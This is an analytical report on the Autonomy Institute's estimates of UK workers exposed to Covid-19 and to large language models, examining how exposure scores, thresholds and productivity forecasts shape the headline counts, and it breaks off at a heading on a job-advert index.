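# Autonomy's analyses of UK jobs exposed to automation and generative AI

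## Autonomy's studies and how a job is scored for exposure

Autonomy, or the Autonomy Institute, is a British non-profit that researches work, welfare and climate policy and argues for shorter working hours. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *The Autonomy Institute*, lists Will Stronge, Kyle Lewis and Julian Siravo as its founders in 2017. Stronge was director of research when Autonomy's AI estimates came out in 2023 and is now chief executive, according to Autonomy's *Our team* page. Autonomy has a consultancy team that helps employers cut hours without cutting pay, so it has an interest in what its figures show.

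Most of those figures come from the Autonomy Data Unit, six data scientists and engineers under Lukas Kikuchi, whose doctorate is from Cambridge and whose field is statistical physics. The unit works for trade unions, charities, newsrooms and campaigners. It began in 2020 with a single project on Covid-19, as the Autonomy Data Unit's *Field Manual* (2026) recounts. Its main analyses of exposed jobs are these:

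- **March 2020.** Kikuchi and Khurana (2020), in *The Jobs at Risk Index (JARI)*, score 273 UK occupations for exposure to Covid-19.
- **November 2023.** Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023), in *GPT-4 (Day Week)*, estimate how many workers in Great Britain could work shorter hours because of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on text that can write, summarise, answer questions and produce code. They map the results by local authority, the area run by one council. On the same day Garcia and colleagues published a US edition by state.
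- **April 2024.** Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2024) repeat the exercise for the Canadian provinces.
- **2025.** The Data Unit builds an AI exposure index from 30 million job adverts with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In mid-2026 the Autonomy Data Unit still listed it as not yet public.

JARI measures exposure to a virus rather than to automation. Its published page breaks the results down by occupation, sex and pay, but not by area. Autonomy's map of the places where AI could change working hours dates from 2023.

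### Exposure, augmentation, automation and job loss

Exposure here means how much a virus or a technology could affect a job's conditions or tasks. For example, a payroll clerk might enter hours, check unusual payments, answer colleagues' questions about their payslips and chase managers for missing forms. This desk job has little exposure to Covid-19, and Kikuchi and Khurana score payroll managers below 15 out of 100 for contact with disease. But it has a good deal of exposure to LLMs, because an LLM could do or speed up much of the work. The job counts as exposed even if the employer has never bought an LLM.

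Suppose the clerk starts drafting replies to payslip questions with a chatbot and finishes them in half the time. This is augmentation, in which a worker uses a tool to do the same task faster or better. If the employer instead installs a system that answers the questions without the clerk, the task has been automated. The clerk still has a job in both cases, because cutting a job is a further decision. An employer with ten payroll clerks and a fifth less work for them can cut two posts, keep all ten and clear the backlog, or give everyone a shorter week. Autonomy argues for the shorter week, but an exposure score provides no grounds for choosing it over the other two.

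Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), who build such scores, make the same distinction in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, separating exposure from displacement, actual adoption and wage forecasts. Hiring data can help show whether exposed jobs then shrink, but the British data so far are hard to interpret. *Canaries in the column?* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, found that advertised vacancies fell more in the more exposed UK occupations, with a rank correlation of −0.70 across 26 occupational categories. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, also found new postings shifting away from exposed occupations after 2022. But the trend had started earlier, and the link disappeared once they accounted for how easily each job can be done remotely. Jobs that suit an LLM also tend to be suited to home working, so a simple correlation cannot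 separate the effects of the two.

### From American scores to British headcounts

In studies like Autonomy's, the analyst usually takes a score for each American occupation, applies it to the matching British one, records how many people work in that occupation, chooses a cut-off score, and counts, by place or sex, the workers in occupations above it.

The American scores come from O\*NET, the US government's database of tasks and working conditions. Its current version has data on 923 occupations and 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. The first step was easy for JARI because O\*NET surveys workers on how close they stand to other people and how often they are exposed to disease, and reports the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. O\*NET has no such question about LLMs, so a person or a model has to rate the tasks.

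The most widely used ratings come from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether an LLM could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if an LLM alone could do that, 0.5 if it would also need extra software or the ability to read images, and 0 otherwise. Mouchel and colleagues then weight each task by its share of working time, so that

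occupation score = sum over all tasks of (share of time × task rating).

With invented figures for the payroll clerk, the sum looks like this:

| Task | Share of week | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering hours and pay changes in the payroll system | 40% | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| Checking unusual payments against contracts | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Answering written questions about payslips | 20% | 1 | 0.200 |
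| Chasing managers in person for missing forms | 15% | 0 | 0.000 |
| **Occupation score** | 100% | | **0.525** |

A score of 0.525 does not mean that 52.5% of the job will disappear. Nor does it mean that the clerk will save 52.5% of the week, since even a task rated 1 may still take up to half as long as it did before.

The 0.5 is a choice about how much credit to give today for a speed-up that depends on software nobody has yet connected, not a measurement. The clerk's score would be 0.20 with no credit and 0.85 with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues varied this weight across all of O\*NET. The version of their index calibrated to real AI usage gave fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings at half credit, but more when only direct exposure was included. They conclude that no data can settle the choice of weight.

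British employment and pay figures use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the official UK list of occupations, whose categories differ from those in the American O\*NET. *Mapping UK SOC2020 to O\*NET* (Day, Dickerson and colleagues, 2023) matched the 412 occupations in the 2020 edition of SOC to the 1,016 in O\*NET. Software compared about 30,000 British job titles with 55,000 American ones, and an expert coder made the final choice. Only 168 British occupations, 41% of the list, had a single American counterpart. The median number of counterparts was two and the maximum was 38. For 64 British occupations, the first pass found no suitable match, and the team had to start from the American occupations instead.

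When several American jobs correspond to one British job, the analyst has to combine their scores, and a plain average will differ from one weighted by employment. Kikuchi and Khurana report that they matched O\*NET to SOC but do not say how they combined scores in these cases.

Even if every UK job title matched an American one perfectly, the job descriptions would still be American. A payroll clerk in Leeds deals with PAYE and National Insurance, while one in Ohio deals with federal and state taxes and the company health plan. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) raises the same problem with IT developers, whose work in the United States may differ substantially from that in India. The gap between American and British jobs is probably smaller, but the O\*NET scores don't show its size.

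One remedy is to describe British jobs directly, which Autonomy does in a database called ASPECTT. It breaks occupations down into skills, tasks, educational qualifications and the technologies people use. Autonomy offers it to unions that want to see which of their members' tasks a machine might take over. It also offers it to councils planning to move workers out of carbon-intensive industries, because the database shows which jobs share enough skills for someone to switch between them. ASPECTT only describes jobs, so someone still has to rate the tasks to estimate a job's exposure.

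Autonomy calls ASPECTT unprecedented in the UK. The government has since published a comparable resource, *The UK Standard Skills Classification* (April 2026), which lists 3,350 occupational skills. The government's *Summary of methodology* also describes a library of 22,583 tasks, which its developers compared with about 8 million British vacancies. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) instead used an LLM to score tasks in the job adverts for 193,497 Civil Service vacancies.

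Employment data from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) give the number of men and women in each occupation. Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, so a payroll clerk in a ten-person firm who also answers the phone and orders stationery is scored the same as a specialist in a bank's payroll department. The method cannot detect whether men and women in the same occupation tend to do different tasks.

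Each occupation has the same score wherever it is done, so the exposure of two local authorities can differ only if their mix of occupations differs. A map made this way shows how occupations are distributed across the country, but not whether employers in Wokingham adopt new software faster than employers in Hull.

Henseke and colleagues partly address this limitation by scoring individual workers. They used the British Skills and Employment Surveys, in which workers rate the importance of up to 44 activities in their own job, to calculate a separate score for each of 5,784 workers in the 2023–24 wave. Two people with the same job title can therefore get different scores. However, the AI ratings behind the scores still vary only by activity and by 25 broad groups of occupations.

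To count exposed workers, an analyst has to choose a cut-off score. With a cut-off of 0.5, the payroll clerk at 0.525 counts as one exposed worker and a colleague at 0.495 counts as none. JARI has cut-offs at 50, 60 and 70 out of 100, each with a different label. There is no natural break in the scores at any of these points, and when many workers score close to a cut-off, a small change in the scores can move many of them across it.

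Henseke and colleagues gave nine LLMs the same tasks and instructions and kept the cut-off at 0.5 throughout. Under 0.1% of British jobs were above the cut-off by one model's ratings, compared with 38% by another's. The rankings of jobs were much more consistent, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 for every pair of models. We can therefore be fairly confident that payroll clerks are more exposed to LLMs than roofers are, but much less confident in any national count of exposed jobs.

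### Automation estimates before language models

Scoring whole occupations goes back to 2013, when Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published estimates of how likely each occupation was to be automated over roughly twenty years. Many later studies copied their approach. ONS (2019) analysed the jobs that 20 million people in England held in 2017 and estimated that 7.4% of them, about 1.5 million, had a high risk of automation, defined as a probability above 70%. Women held 70.2% of these high-risk jobs. The study rated waiters, shelf fillers and elementary sales workers most at risk, and doctors and university teachers least.

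Nearly ten years after Frey and Osborne's estimate, Resolution Foundation's *Adopt adapt and improve* (2022) found that the UK employment rate had risen every year from 2013 until the pandemic, reaching a record 76.3%. Some of the occupations scored as most at risk had also grown. The estimate covered twenty years, so growth in the first half does not refute it, but it is a reason not to read such estimates as counts of jobs about to disappear.

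The older estimates are also a poor guide to LLMs because the pattern has reversed. ONS found the risk highest in low-skilled, routine work, whereas in Henseke and colleagues' index, high-skill occupation groups rank 37 percentile points above lower-skilled ones. The totals depend heavily on what researchers count. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, from January 2026, cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 70% of UK workers are in occupations with tasks AI could perform or enhance. That is more than nine times the ONS share, but it covers a different technology and uses a far looser test.

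Other organisations mapped automation risk by place before 2023. A 2018 report from the think tank Centre for Cities, summarised in IZA World of Labor's *Automation could deepen the UK's north–south economic divide* (2018), put the greatest risk in the Midlands and the north of England. Localis' *The Automation Impact*, produced with Sky News, picked out Corby and North Warwickshire. Autonomy seems to have published no automation index by local area in those years. The map it published in 2020, in Jones, Calvert Jump and Kikuchi's *Public Sector as Pioneer*, showed public sector employment.

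The nearest thing is *A Future Fit For Wales* (Calvert Jump, Frayne and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. It applied the ONS risk figures to Wales as a whole and marked six of nine broad occupation groups as being at high risk because ONS classed at least half the jobs in each as "at risk". This cannot be the same definition of high risk as the one behind the 7.4% figure for England. No group in the report's chart holds more than 22.5% of Welsh jobs, so any six of the nine hold at least 32.5%. If half of those are at risk, that is at least 16% of all jobs in Wales, more than double the English share. Most likely, the chart also counts jobs that ONS rated as medium risk.

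## The Jobs at Risk Index of 2020

JARI came out on 24 March 2020, the day after the UK went into lockdown. The *New York Times* had recently charted American jobs by how often workers are exposed to disease and how close they work to other people. Kikuchi and Khurana did the same for 273 British occupations. They added pay, the number of men and women in each job, and the Risk Indication Factor (RIF), a score from 0 to 100 that combines exposure and proximity.

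### Combining two scores into one

Both measures come from O\*NET survey answers on a five-point scale. According to ONS, which later used the same two questions, the average answer is converted to a score by subtracting 1, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100, so an average of 4 becomes 75. On physical proximity (P), 75 means working at arm's length from other people and 100 means nearly touching them. On exposure to disease (E), 0 means never, 25 at least once a year, 50 at least once a month, 75 at least once a week and 100 every day. Kikuchi and Khurana's page swaps the labels for 25 and 50, as a comparison with O\*NET's answer categories shows. This probably didn't affect the results, because O\*NET supplies the scores already converted.

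To combine the scores, Kikuchi and Khurana treat E and P as the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. They find the long side by Pythagoras' theorem, then express it as a percentage of the longest possible one, for a job scoring 100 on both. This simplifies to

RIF = √((E² + P²) / 2).

Care workers score 63 for exposure and 84 for proximity. The squares, 3,969 and 7,056, add up to 11,025. Half of that is 5,512.5, and its square root is 74.2. The table compares the RIF with a plain average for three occupations:

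| Occupation | Exposure (E) | Proximity (P) | RIF | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 95 | 94 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Care workers and home carers | 63 | 84 | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| Sales assistants | 19 | 69 | 50.6 | 44.0 |

The two methods agree when E and P are close together, but the RIF is higher when they are far apart. Kikuchi and Khurana call an occupation "At Risk" from a RIF of 50. Sales assistants qualify with a RIF of 51, but would not with the 44 that the other method gives. They are one of the largest occupations in the UK, so the headline count of people at risk depends heavily on the formula. At the extreme, a job with no exposure to disease but constant near-touching contact would have a RIF of 71, enough for the top "High Risk" category.

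Kikuchi and Khurana use this formula because closeness and exposure to disease can each add to the risk independently. The O\*NET answers describe ordinary times, when a shop assistant rarely had to think about infectious customers. By March 2020 any customer might have had the virus, so it made sense to give proximity some weight of its own, though one could argue for multiplying the scores because catching a virus requires being near an infected person.

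The RIF ranks jobs only roughly, and a RIF of 74 does not mean a 74% chance of infection. An exposure score of 100 means contact with disease every day and a score of 50 can mean once a month, so doubling the score can mean twenty times as many contacts.

### Who does the High Risk work

The average RIF across all occupations is 50, so "At Risk" means little more than above average. Kikuchi and Khurana's page gives the number of people in these jobs as 10 million in one place and nearly 11 million in another. About 5 million work in occupations with a RIF above 60, the threshold for "Significant Risk".

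Most of the findings concern the 28 High Risk occupations, which have a RIF of 70 or more (the published list has only 27 entries). Most are health and care jobs, including doctors, dentists, midwives, care workers and hospital porters, but the group also includes prison officers, nursery nurses, vets, undertakers and caretakers. Kikuchi and Khurana class 22 of the 28 as key-worker jobs, so many of these workers had to keep going to work during the lockdown.

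Of the 3,243,400 people working in High Risk occupations, 2,522,900 are women, or 77.8% (the page gives 77%). Across the whole index, occupations in which at least 70% of workers are women have an average RIF of 63, compared with 43 for male-dominated ones.

Pay tends to fall as the RIF rises. Kikuchi and Khurana fitted the trend with a Theil–Sen regression, which takes the median of the slopes between pairs of points and so limits the influence of a few very well-paid occupations. Pay still varies widely within the High Risk group. Full-time pharmacists typically earned £804 a week and pharmacy assistants £345. The group's average was £574, or £552 without doctors, compared with a national full-time median of £585. The £11 difference means little because the £574 is an average of occupational medians, while the £585 is the median for individual workers.

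### Are 98% of the low-paid High Risk workers women?

The most quoted finding is that women make up 98% of High Risk workers on "poverty wages". Kikuchi and Khurana set the poverty line at two-thirds of the full-time median, or £390 a week, and count 1,046,400 women and 14,000 men below it.

Autonomy did not have each individual's pay, so it used the median full-time pay of women in each High Risk occupation. If that median was below £390, it counted every woman in the occupation. It did the same for men, using the men's median.

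Care work, by far the largest occupation in the group with 777,000 workers, shows the effect of using separate medians for men and women. The median for women was £384, so all the women are counted as earning poverty wages, including the nearly half of full-timers who earned more than the median. The median for men was £408, so none of the men are counted, including those who earned £350. A single median for both sexes would have been £391, which would have put the whole occupation £1 above the poverty line.

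A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. The Women's Budget Group's *Economic impact of Covid-19* (2020), evidence to a parliamentary committee from a network that studies how economic policy affects women, puts women at 83% of the social care workforce. If the same share holds for care workers, about 645,000 of them are women and 132,000 are men. Three ways of treating them give these results:

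| Treatment of care workers | Total on "poverty wages" | Share who are women |
|---|---|---|
| Women counted, men not (as published) | 1,060,000 | 99% |
| Both counted | 1,192,000 | 88% |
| Neither counted | 415,000 | 97% |

(The published counts give 98.7%, which the page rounds down to 98%.) None of these is a count of low earners either. Suppose that 52% of the women in care work and 45% of the men earned less than £390. These shares are invented but plausible given the medians. Women would then be 85% of low-paid care workers, barely more than their share of all care workers.

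The £355 average wage that Kikuchi and Khurana give for the million workers also looks wrong. If 645,000 of them typically earned £384 and the rest earned £345, the lowest figure in the group, the average would be about £369. The £355 is most likely an average that weights each occupation equally or leaves out care workers.

Kikuchi and Khurana's poverty-pay line, two-thirds of the median, is a common definition of low pay, but poverty usually refers to household income, and a care worker's partner may earn much more or nothing. Using hourly pay also changes the result. ONS put the low-pay line for 2019 at £8.85 an hour, two-thirds of the median for all employees, including part-timers. A woman earning £384 a week would have to work more than 43 hours to fall below that. Dental nurses and care escorts are on the poverty-pay list, yet ONS puts median pay in both occupations at £9.45 an hour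 or more.

However, the count misses some low-paid women in occupations with better full-time pay, because the medians cover only full-time staff, while the headcounts include part-timers. In 2019, 32.9% of part-time jobs were low-paid by the hourly definition, compared with 9.6% of full-time jobs, and women hold most part-time jobs.

The 98% is therefore not a share of individual low earners, and the true share was probably lower. But women did hold more than three-quarters of High Risk jobs, a headcount that does not depend on any pay threshold. The low-paid occupations in the group, such as nursery nurses and dental nurses, also employ mostly women. Female care workers earned about £200 a week less than the national full-time median, and male care workers about £177 less.

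### How campaigners used the figures

Six days after JARI came out, the Women's Budget Group's *Low paid women at highest risk of exposure to Covid 19* (2020) used the 77% and 98% figures to call for sick pay that everyone could get and live on, and for better pay in care work in the longer term. The case for sick pay doesn't depend on the 98% figure. A post by the Women's Budget Group explained that statutory sick pay was £94.25 a week and went only to people earning at least £118 a week, which many part-time carers on zero-hours contracts might not earn. The post also noted that the High Risk jobs left out supermarket and delivery staff.

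The group then repeated the figures in its report *Crises Collide* (2020) and in evidence to two committees of MPs, to the Women and Equalities Committee in *The Impact of Covid-19 on those with Protected Characteristics* (2020) and to the Treasury Committee. All three describe the million workers as earning less than 60% of the median wage, but Kikuchi and Khurana had used two-thirds. At 60%, the threshold would be £351 a week, women care workers would be above it, and well over half of the million would be excluded.

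Press coverage treated the occupational medians as if they described individual workers. The journalist Catherine Early reported in *Women fighting Covid-19 on poverty pay* that 98% of full-time workers earning poverty wages in High Risk jobs were women. Early also listed pharmacists among the low-paid, presumably meaning pharmacy assistants.

United Voices of the World (UVW), a union with many migrant members in cleaning and portering, saw the index as useful in pay disputes. Shaw (2020), who edited the union's campaign communications, called the findings "crucial ammunition" but wanted to know about ethnic minority and migrant workers, for whom JARI gives no separate figures. Shaw also counted cleaners among the most exposed, although they are not on the High Risk list. JARI gives cleaning an empty office the same score as cleaning a Covid-19 ward, which one UVW member, a 59-year-old hospital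 cleaner with diabetes, had just done for five days in a paper-thin mask.

### The official analysis and the death rates

ONS published an analysis on 11 May 2020. It used the same two O\*NET questions but plotted the scores separately, so its results do not depend on a formula like the RIF. It identified a smaller top group of 16 occupations with very close contact and daily exposure to disease. Women held 75% of these jobs, close to the figure in JARI. ONS also supplied some of what Shaw had asked for, reporting that one in five workers in the group came from Black and minority ethnic backgrounds, compared with 11% of all workers.

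The two analyses look rather different on pay. Only 6 of the 16 occupations had median hourly pay below the national median of £13.21. The most exposed jobs are largely health professions, many of which pay well, so the link between low pay and risk is weaker at the very top of the scale than Kikuchi and Khurana's summary suggests.

Neither analysis measured infections. The nearest check is ONS's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) related deaths by occupation, England and Wales* (2020), which covers people aged 20 to 64 whose deaths were registered between 9 March and 25 May. The rates below are deaths per 100,000, adjusted for age:

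| Occupation | RIF | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 95 | 15.3 | 50.4 |
| Care workers and home carers | 74 | 25.9 | 71.1 |
| Sales assistants | 51 | 15.7 | 34.2 |
| Everyone aged 20 to 64 | – | 9.7 | 19.1 |

All three occupations had raised death rates for both sexes, which partly supports counting sales assistants as at risk. But the index ranked the occupations in the wrong order, since care workers died at a higher rate than nurses despite having a RIF 20 points lower. Humberstone (2020), in *Understanding the impact of coronavirus on the workforce*, suggested that health workers may have had more protective equipment and known more about avoiding infection. O\*NET's answers date from before the pandemic, so they could not reflect either factor.

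Other occupations fit less well. Male security guards had a rate of 74.0 and male taxi drivers 65.3, but neither job is on the High Risk list. Male book-keepers, payroll managers and wages clerks had a rate of 34.5, based on only 26 deaths. This was about the same as the rate for male sales assistants, even though payroll managers have a low score for exposure to disease. Men accounted for nearly two-thirds of all deaths, although women did most of the High Risk work.

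The ONS adjusted for age but not for ethnicity, deprivation or the jobs of other people in the household, so these rates can't show how many people caught the virus at work. The death rate among taxi drivers, for example, may reflect crowded homes in poor parts of London as well as contact with passengers.

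## The 2023 estimate of hours that language models could save

In *GPT-4 (Day Week)*, Garcia and colleagues estimate how much working time LLMs could free up in Great Britain by 2033. They count workers as able to move to a four-day, 32-hour week on the same pay where they expect LLMs to raise productivity by 20%, and as able to cut their hours by a tenth where they expect a gain of at least 10%. Unlike JARI, this method requires the analyst to convert exposure into time.

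### Results by country and place

Garcia and colleagues put 8.8 million workers, 28% of the workforce, above the 20% threshold and 27.9 million, or 88%, above the 10% one. Hurst (2023), in *Millions could be working a four-day week by 2033 thanks to AI*, described the 27.9 million as a further group, and ITPro's *Generative AI could be the key to delivering a four-day working week* called them "additional". But the two figures add up to 36.7 million, more than the whole workforce of about 32 million, so the larger group must include the smaller. That leaves three groups:

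| Productivity gain by 2033 | Workers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 8.8 million | 28% |
| 10% to 20% | 19.1 million | 60% |
| Under 10% | about 3.8 million | 12% |

For most British workers, then, the estimate points to roughly half a day off a week rather than a whole one.

In London, 33% of workers (1.5 million) could work a four-day week, a 20% cut in hours, and 89% could cut their hours by 10%. Subtracting London from the national totals gives 27% and 88% for the rest of the country. The share who could cut their hours by 10% is therefore almost the same in London as elsewhere, and only the share who could cut them by 20% varies much by region.

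The local authorities with the highest shares include the City of London, Wokingham, Elmbridge, Wandsworth, St Albans and Westminster. Houghton (2023) adds Kensington and Chelsea and Richmond upon Thames in *These 8 UK areas are most likely to introduce a 4-day working*. At least a third of workers could move to a four-day week in 44 authorities in England and Wales, 18 of them in London, according to Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions*.

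Garcia and colleagues most likely counted people by where they live, not where they work. Wokingham, Elmbridge and St Albans are commuter areas, and the London figures imply a workforce of about 4.5 million, while the capital has well over 5 million jobs. If the count is by residence, the City of London's place on the list depends on a few thousand working residents, not the several hundred thousand people who commute to its offices. A council that wanted to encourage local employers to shorten hours would need a count by workplace.

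The North American editions report that 35 million US workers (28%) could work a four-day week and 128 million (71%) could cut their hours by a tenth. For Canada, the figures are 5.6 million (25%) and 20 million (91%), which both imply a workforce of about 22 million. The US figures are inconsistent, since 35 million is 28% of 125 million, while 128 million is 71% of 180 million. About 161 million Americans had jobs at the time, so if the headcounts are right, the shares should be nearer 22% and 80%.

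The US summary's list of the ten places with the highest shares supports the lower figure for the four-day week. Garcia and colleagues note that more than 25% of workers in each place, from the District of Columbia to Connecticut, could move to four days. A 25% threshold would not set these places apart if the national share were 28%. The British totals are consistent with each other. They imply workforces of 31.4 and 31.7 million, and rounding can explain the difference.

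### Where the productivity gain comes from

The summary of the British edition says the estimate builds on leading analyses of LLMs but doesn't name them. Hurst identifies two inputs, O\*NET and a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would raise productivity by 1.5% a year. In its launch post, which DailyAI reproduced, Autonomy credits data from Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). None of these accounts mentions the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which were already the best-known scores for LLMs.

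The IMF data probably come from Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*. They found that advanced economies are more exposed than emerging ones because more of their workers are professionals and managers. ITPro quotes a passage from Autonomy's report that attributes much the same finding to IMF research.

The choice matters because the two sets of scores measure different things, and the Eloundou ratings are about time. Tasks that score 0 are class E0, and those that an LLM alone can do in half the time are E1. Tasks that get half credit are E2 if they need extra software and E3 if they need images. Human annotators and GPT-4 both applied this rubric, which covered 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations, according to The Decoder. The main result was that LLMs could affect at least 10% of the work of about 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of 19%.

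The IMF's measure starts instead from the abilities an occupation requires and how far AI has advanced in each. It then adjusts for factors that might shield the job, such as its social, ethical or physical setting. IMF slides use judges as an example of an occupation that is highly exposed but also shielded. The score can show that judges are more exposed than roofers, but it doesn't measure time. To estimate hours saved, an analyst needs a productivity figure from another source, which would explain the use of Goldman's 1.5%.

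One can estimate the hours saved directly from the Eloundou classes. For example, the payroll clerk from earlier, now on a 40-hour week, spends 20% of it answering written questions (E1), 65% on tasks that need extra software (E2) and the rest chasing managers in person. If an LLM halves the time for the written questions, the clerk saves 4 hours and needs 36. If the employer also installs the software and it halves the time for the E2 tasks, the clerk saves 17 hours and needs 23. The 36-hour week just meets Autonomy's lower target, and the 23-hour week is far shorter than a four-day week. Both results depend on the assumption that each exposed task takes exactly half as long.

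The share of the week saved is the share spent on affected tasks multiplied by the proportion of time saved on them. To save a fifth of the week, a worker must spend 40% of it on tasks that an LLM can shorten by half, or 80% on tasks that it can shorten by a quarter.

Goldman's gain of 1.5% a year compounds to 16.1% over ten years. This is an average, so Garcia and colleagues must have given some occupations more and others less. The summary doesn't explain how they did this or how they matched American occupations to British ones. The simplest method would be to scale the gain by exposure, in which case an occupation would need 1.25 times the average gain to reach 20% and 0.62 times to reach 10%.

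The published results fit that method quite well. If gains follow a bell curve across workers, with 28% of workers gaining more than 20% and 88% gaining more than 10%, the average gain is 16.7%, close to Goldman's 16.1%. A bell curve can be fitted to any two such points, but its average could have been far from Goldman's figure. If this reconstruction is right, Goldman's forecast largely determines how many workers are counted nationally, and the exposure scores mainly determine which ones.

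The forecast also depends on how quickly employers adopt LLMs. Computer Weekly quotes Autonomy's report as identifying "an opportunity and not a destiny". In an interview for *AI should make the 4-day work week possible for millions of workers* (Prakash, 2023), Stronge said the estimate showed what "a full optimization of the tech would do". He expected the big productivity gains to come once LLMs were as common as email, which he thought was still some way off.

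More than two years later, Goldman had still not seen widespread productivity gains, according to Fortune (2026). If the gains begin in 2027, AI alone would have to raise productivity by about 2.15% a year to reach the same 16.1% by the end of 2033. That is still possible because models are now far more capable than GPT-4, but the late start makes the date less certain.

### Why a 20% gain falls short of a four-day week

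The Star's *Could artificial intelligence fuel the move to a four-day workweek?* (2023) gives the change in hours as 40 to 32, a cut of 20%. A 20% rise in productivity is not enough for that if output is to stay the same. Productivity is output per hour, so the hours needed are

new hours = old hours ÷ (1 + productivity gain).

With a gain of 20%, this is 40 ÷ 1.2, or 33.3 hours. Getting to 32 takes a gain of 25%.

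| Productivity gain | Hours needed for the same output | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.4 | 9.1% |
| 11.1% | 36.0 | 10.0% |
| 16.1% (Goldman's average over ten years) | 34.5 | 13.8% |
| 20% | 33.3 | 16.7% |
| 25% | 32.0 | 20.0% |

The estimate most likely treats a gain in productivity as an equal cut in hours. The two percentages would agree if Garcia and colleagues used "20%" to mean time saved on the same work, but in their summary they attribute London's 20% reduction in working time to "AI-led productivity gains of 20%" and pair a 10% productivity improvement with a 10% cut in hours. Goldman's figure is also for productivity. The bell curve supports this reading too, because if its thresholds were 25% and 11.1%, the productivity gains needed to cut hours by 20% and 10%, its average would have to be 20.4%, well above Goldman's 16.1%.

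The error is modest for a single employer. Someone who becomes 20% more productive and moves from 40 hours to 32 produces 4% less than before on the same pay. Autonomy expects a shorter week itself to improve performance through better health and fewer sick days, and its report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, treats these benefits as additional to the modelled gains from AI. If they raised productivity by a further 4%, they would make up for the lost output.

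The error in the national headcount could be large, because many workers may have gains between 20% and 25%. On the bell curve above, only about 7% of workers, or 2.3 million, would reach 25%. A more lopsided curve, with a long tail of very large gains, gives about 4 million. The true distribution could differ from both, but either curve would cut the 8.8 million by more than half. Moving the lower threshold from 10% to 11.1% has a much smaller effect, reducing the 88% to between 82% and 84%.

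The gain needed for a 32-hour week also depends on how many hours people work now. A full-time week in the NHS is 37.5 hours rather than 40, so someone on that contract needs a gain of only 17.2%. Goldman's average gain would bring them to 32.3 hours, almost a four-day week as Autonomy defines it. Counting the people who could reach 32 hours would therefore give a different answer from counting those who could cut their hours by 20%, but Autonomy's summary uses both descriptions for the same 8.8 million people. It calls the 32 hours a "full-time equivalent", so a part-timer on 20 hours would presumably move to 16.

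ITPro cites a Slack survey from the time, which covered more than 18,000 desk workers. Those already using automation estimated that it saved them 3.6 hours a week, or 9% of a 40-hour week, slightly below Autonomy's lower target. These savings were self-reported and came from all kinds of automation, in jobs that suit it. Autonomy's 88% would have to include many people who don't work at a desk.

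### How much the count depends on the scores

The British index by Henseke and colleagues can be used to test how reliable such counts are. Nine LLMs rated its 44 work activities: three versions of Google's Gemini, five of OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese model GLM 5.2. Each model used the four Eloundou classes, with the same half credit for E2 and E3 but a saving of 25% instead of 50%. It assigned probabilities to the classes, so for "solving problems" in a given occupation it could put some weight on E0 and some on E1.

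The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranges from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model. In the UK workforce of about 31.6 million that Autonomy used, that is between fewer than 32,000 people and 12 million. The required time saving affects the result almost as much as the choice of model. When Henseke and colleagues raised it from a quarter to a half without changing the other instructions, the share fell from 29% to 4%, or from about 9.2 million people to 1.3 million. The order of the jobs hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across workers.

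These counts measure something different from Autonomy's. A score above 0.5 is not equivalent to a 20% gain in productivity, so the similarity between 29% and Autonomy's 28% is a coincidence. But the counts show how much a headcount can change even when the jobs stay the same.

Newer models did not consistently rate jobs as more exposed, even though they can do more. The average score fell from 0.40 to 0.29 across the three versions of Gemini, while across the GPT models it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. Task rankings differed as much between versions of Gemini as between models from different companies. Repeating the question to the same model made little difference, so an analyst who ran only one model several times would think the estimates were more precise than they are.

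Averaging all nine models gives a much more reliable ranking, but it can't remove an error that they share. LLMs learn from text that includes articles about which jobs AI will affect, so they may all repeat the same conventional wisdom. Henseke and colleagues looked for outside evidence and found that workers in higher-scoring jobs use AI more. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, reported use of AI software rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth of jobs and stayed below 10% in the least exposed fifth. They also found that people use Anthropic's Claude more often for higher-scoring activities. However, the 44 activities cover only about a third of working time, and the index relies on the rest being similar.

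All this supports Autonomy's geographic comparison more than its count of workers. Wokingham probably has a larger share of exposed jobs than most places, whichever model supplies the scores, but the 28% figure depends on how high the scores are or on the forecast used to scale them.

Henseke and colleagues break down exposure by occupation and sex, which Autonomy's summary does not. On a scale where the average job scores near 50, senior managers, professionals and technicians score 69, and junior managers, associate professionals and clerical workers score 65. Workers in skilled trades, personal services and sales score 29, and machine operatives, elementary workers and customer service staff score 14. Research and development managers, IT professionals and media professionals have the highest scores, while elementary construction workers have the lowest. Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research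 group at the University of Pennsylvania, used the Eloundou ratings to study exposure in the United States. It found that exposure generally rises with pay until roughly the 80th to 90th percentile, then falls sharply in the best-paid occupations.

On Henseke's index, women and men in Britain are almost equally exposed, with a gap of 0.04 points out of 100 that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Pizzinelli and colleagues found women more exposed than men in the countries they studied. If Garcia and colleagues did use the IMF scores, breaking down their 8.8 million by sex might show a gap that Henseke's index would not.

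### The index built from job adverts

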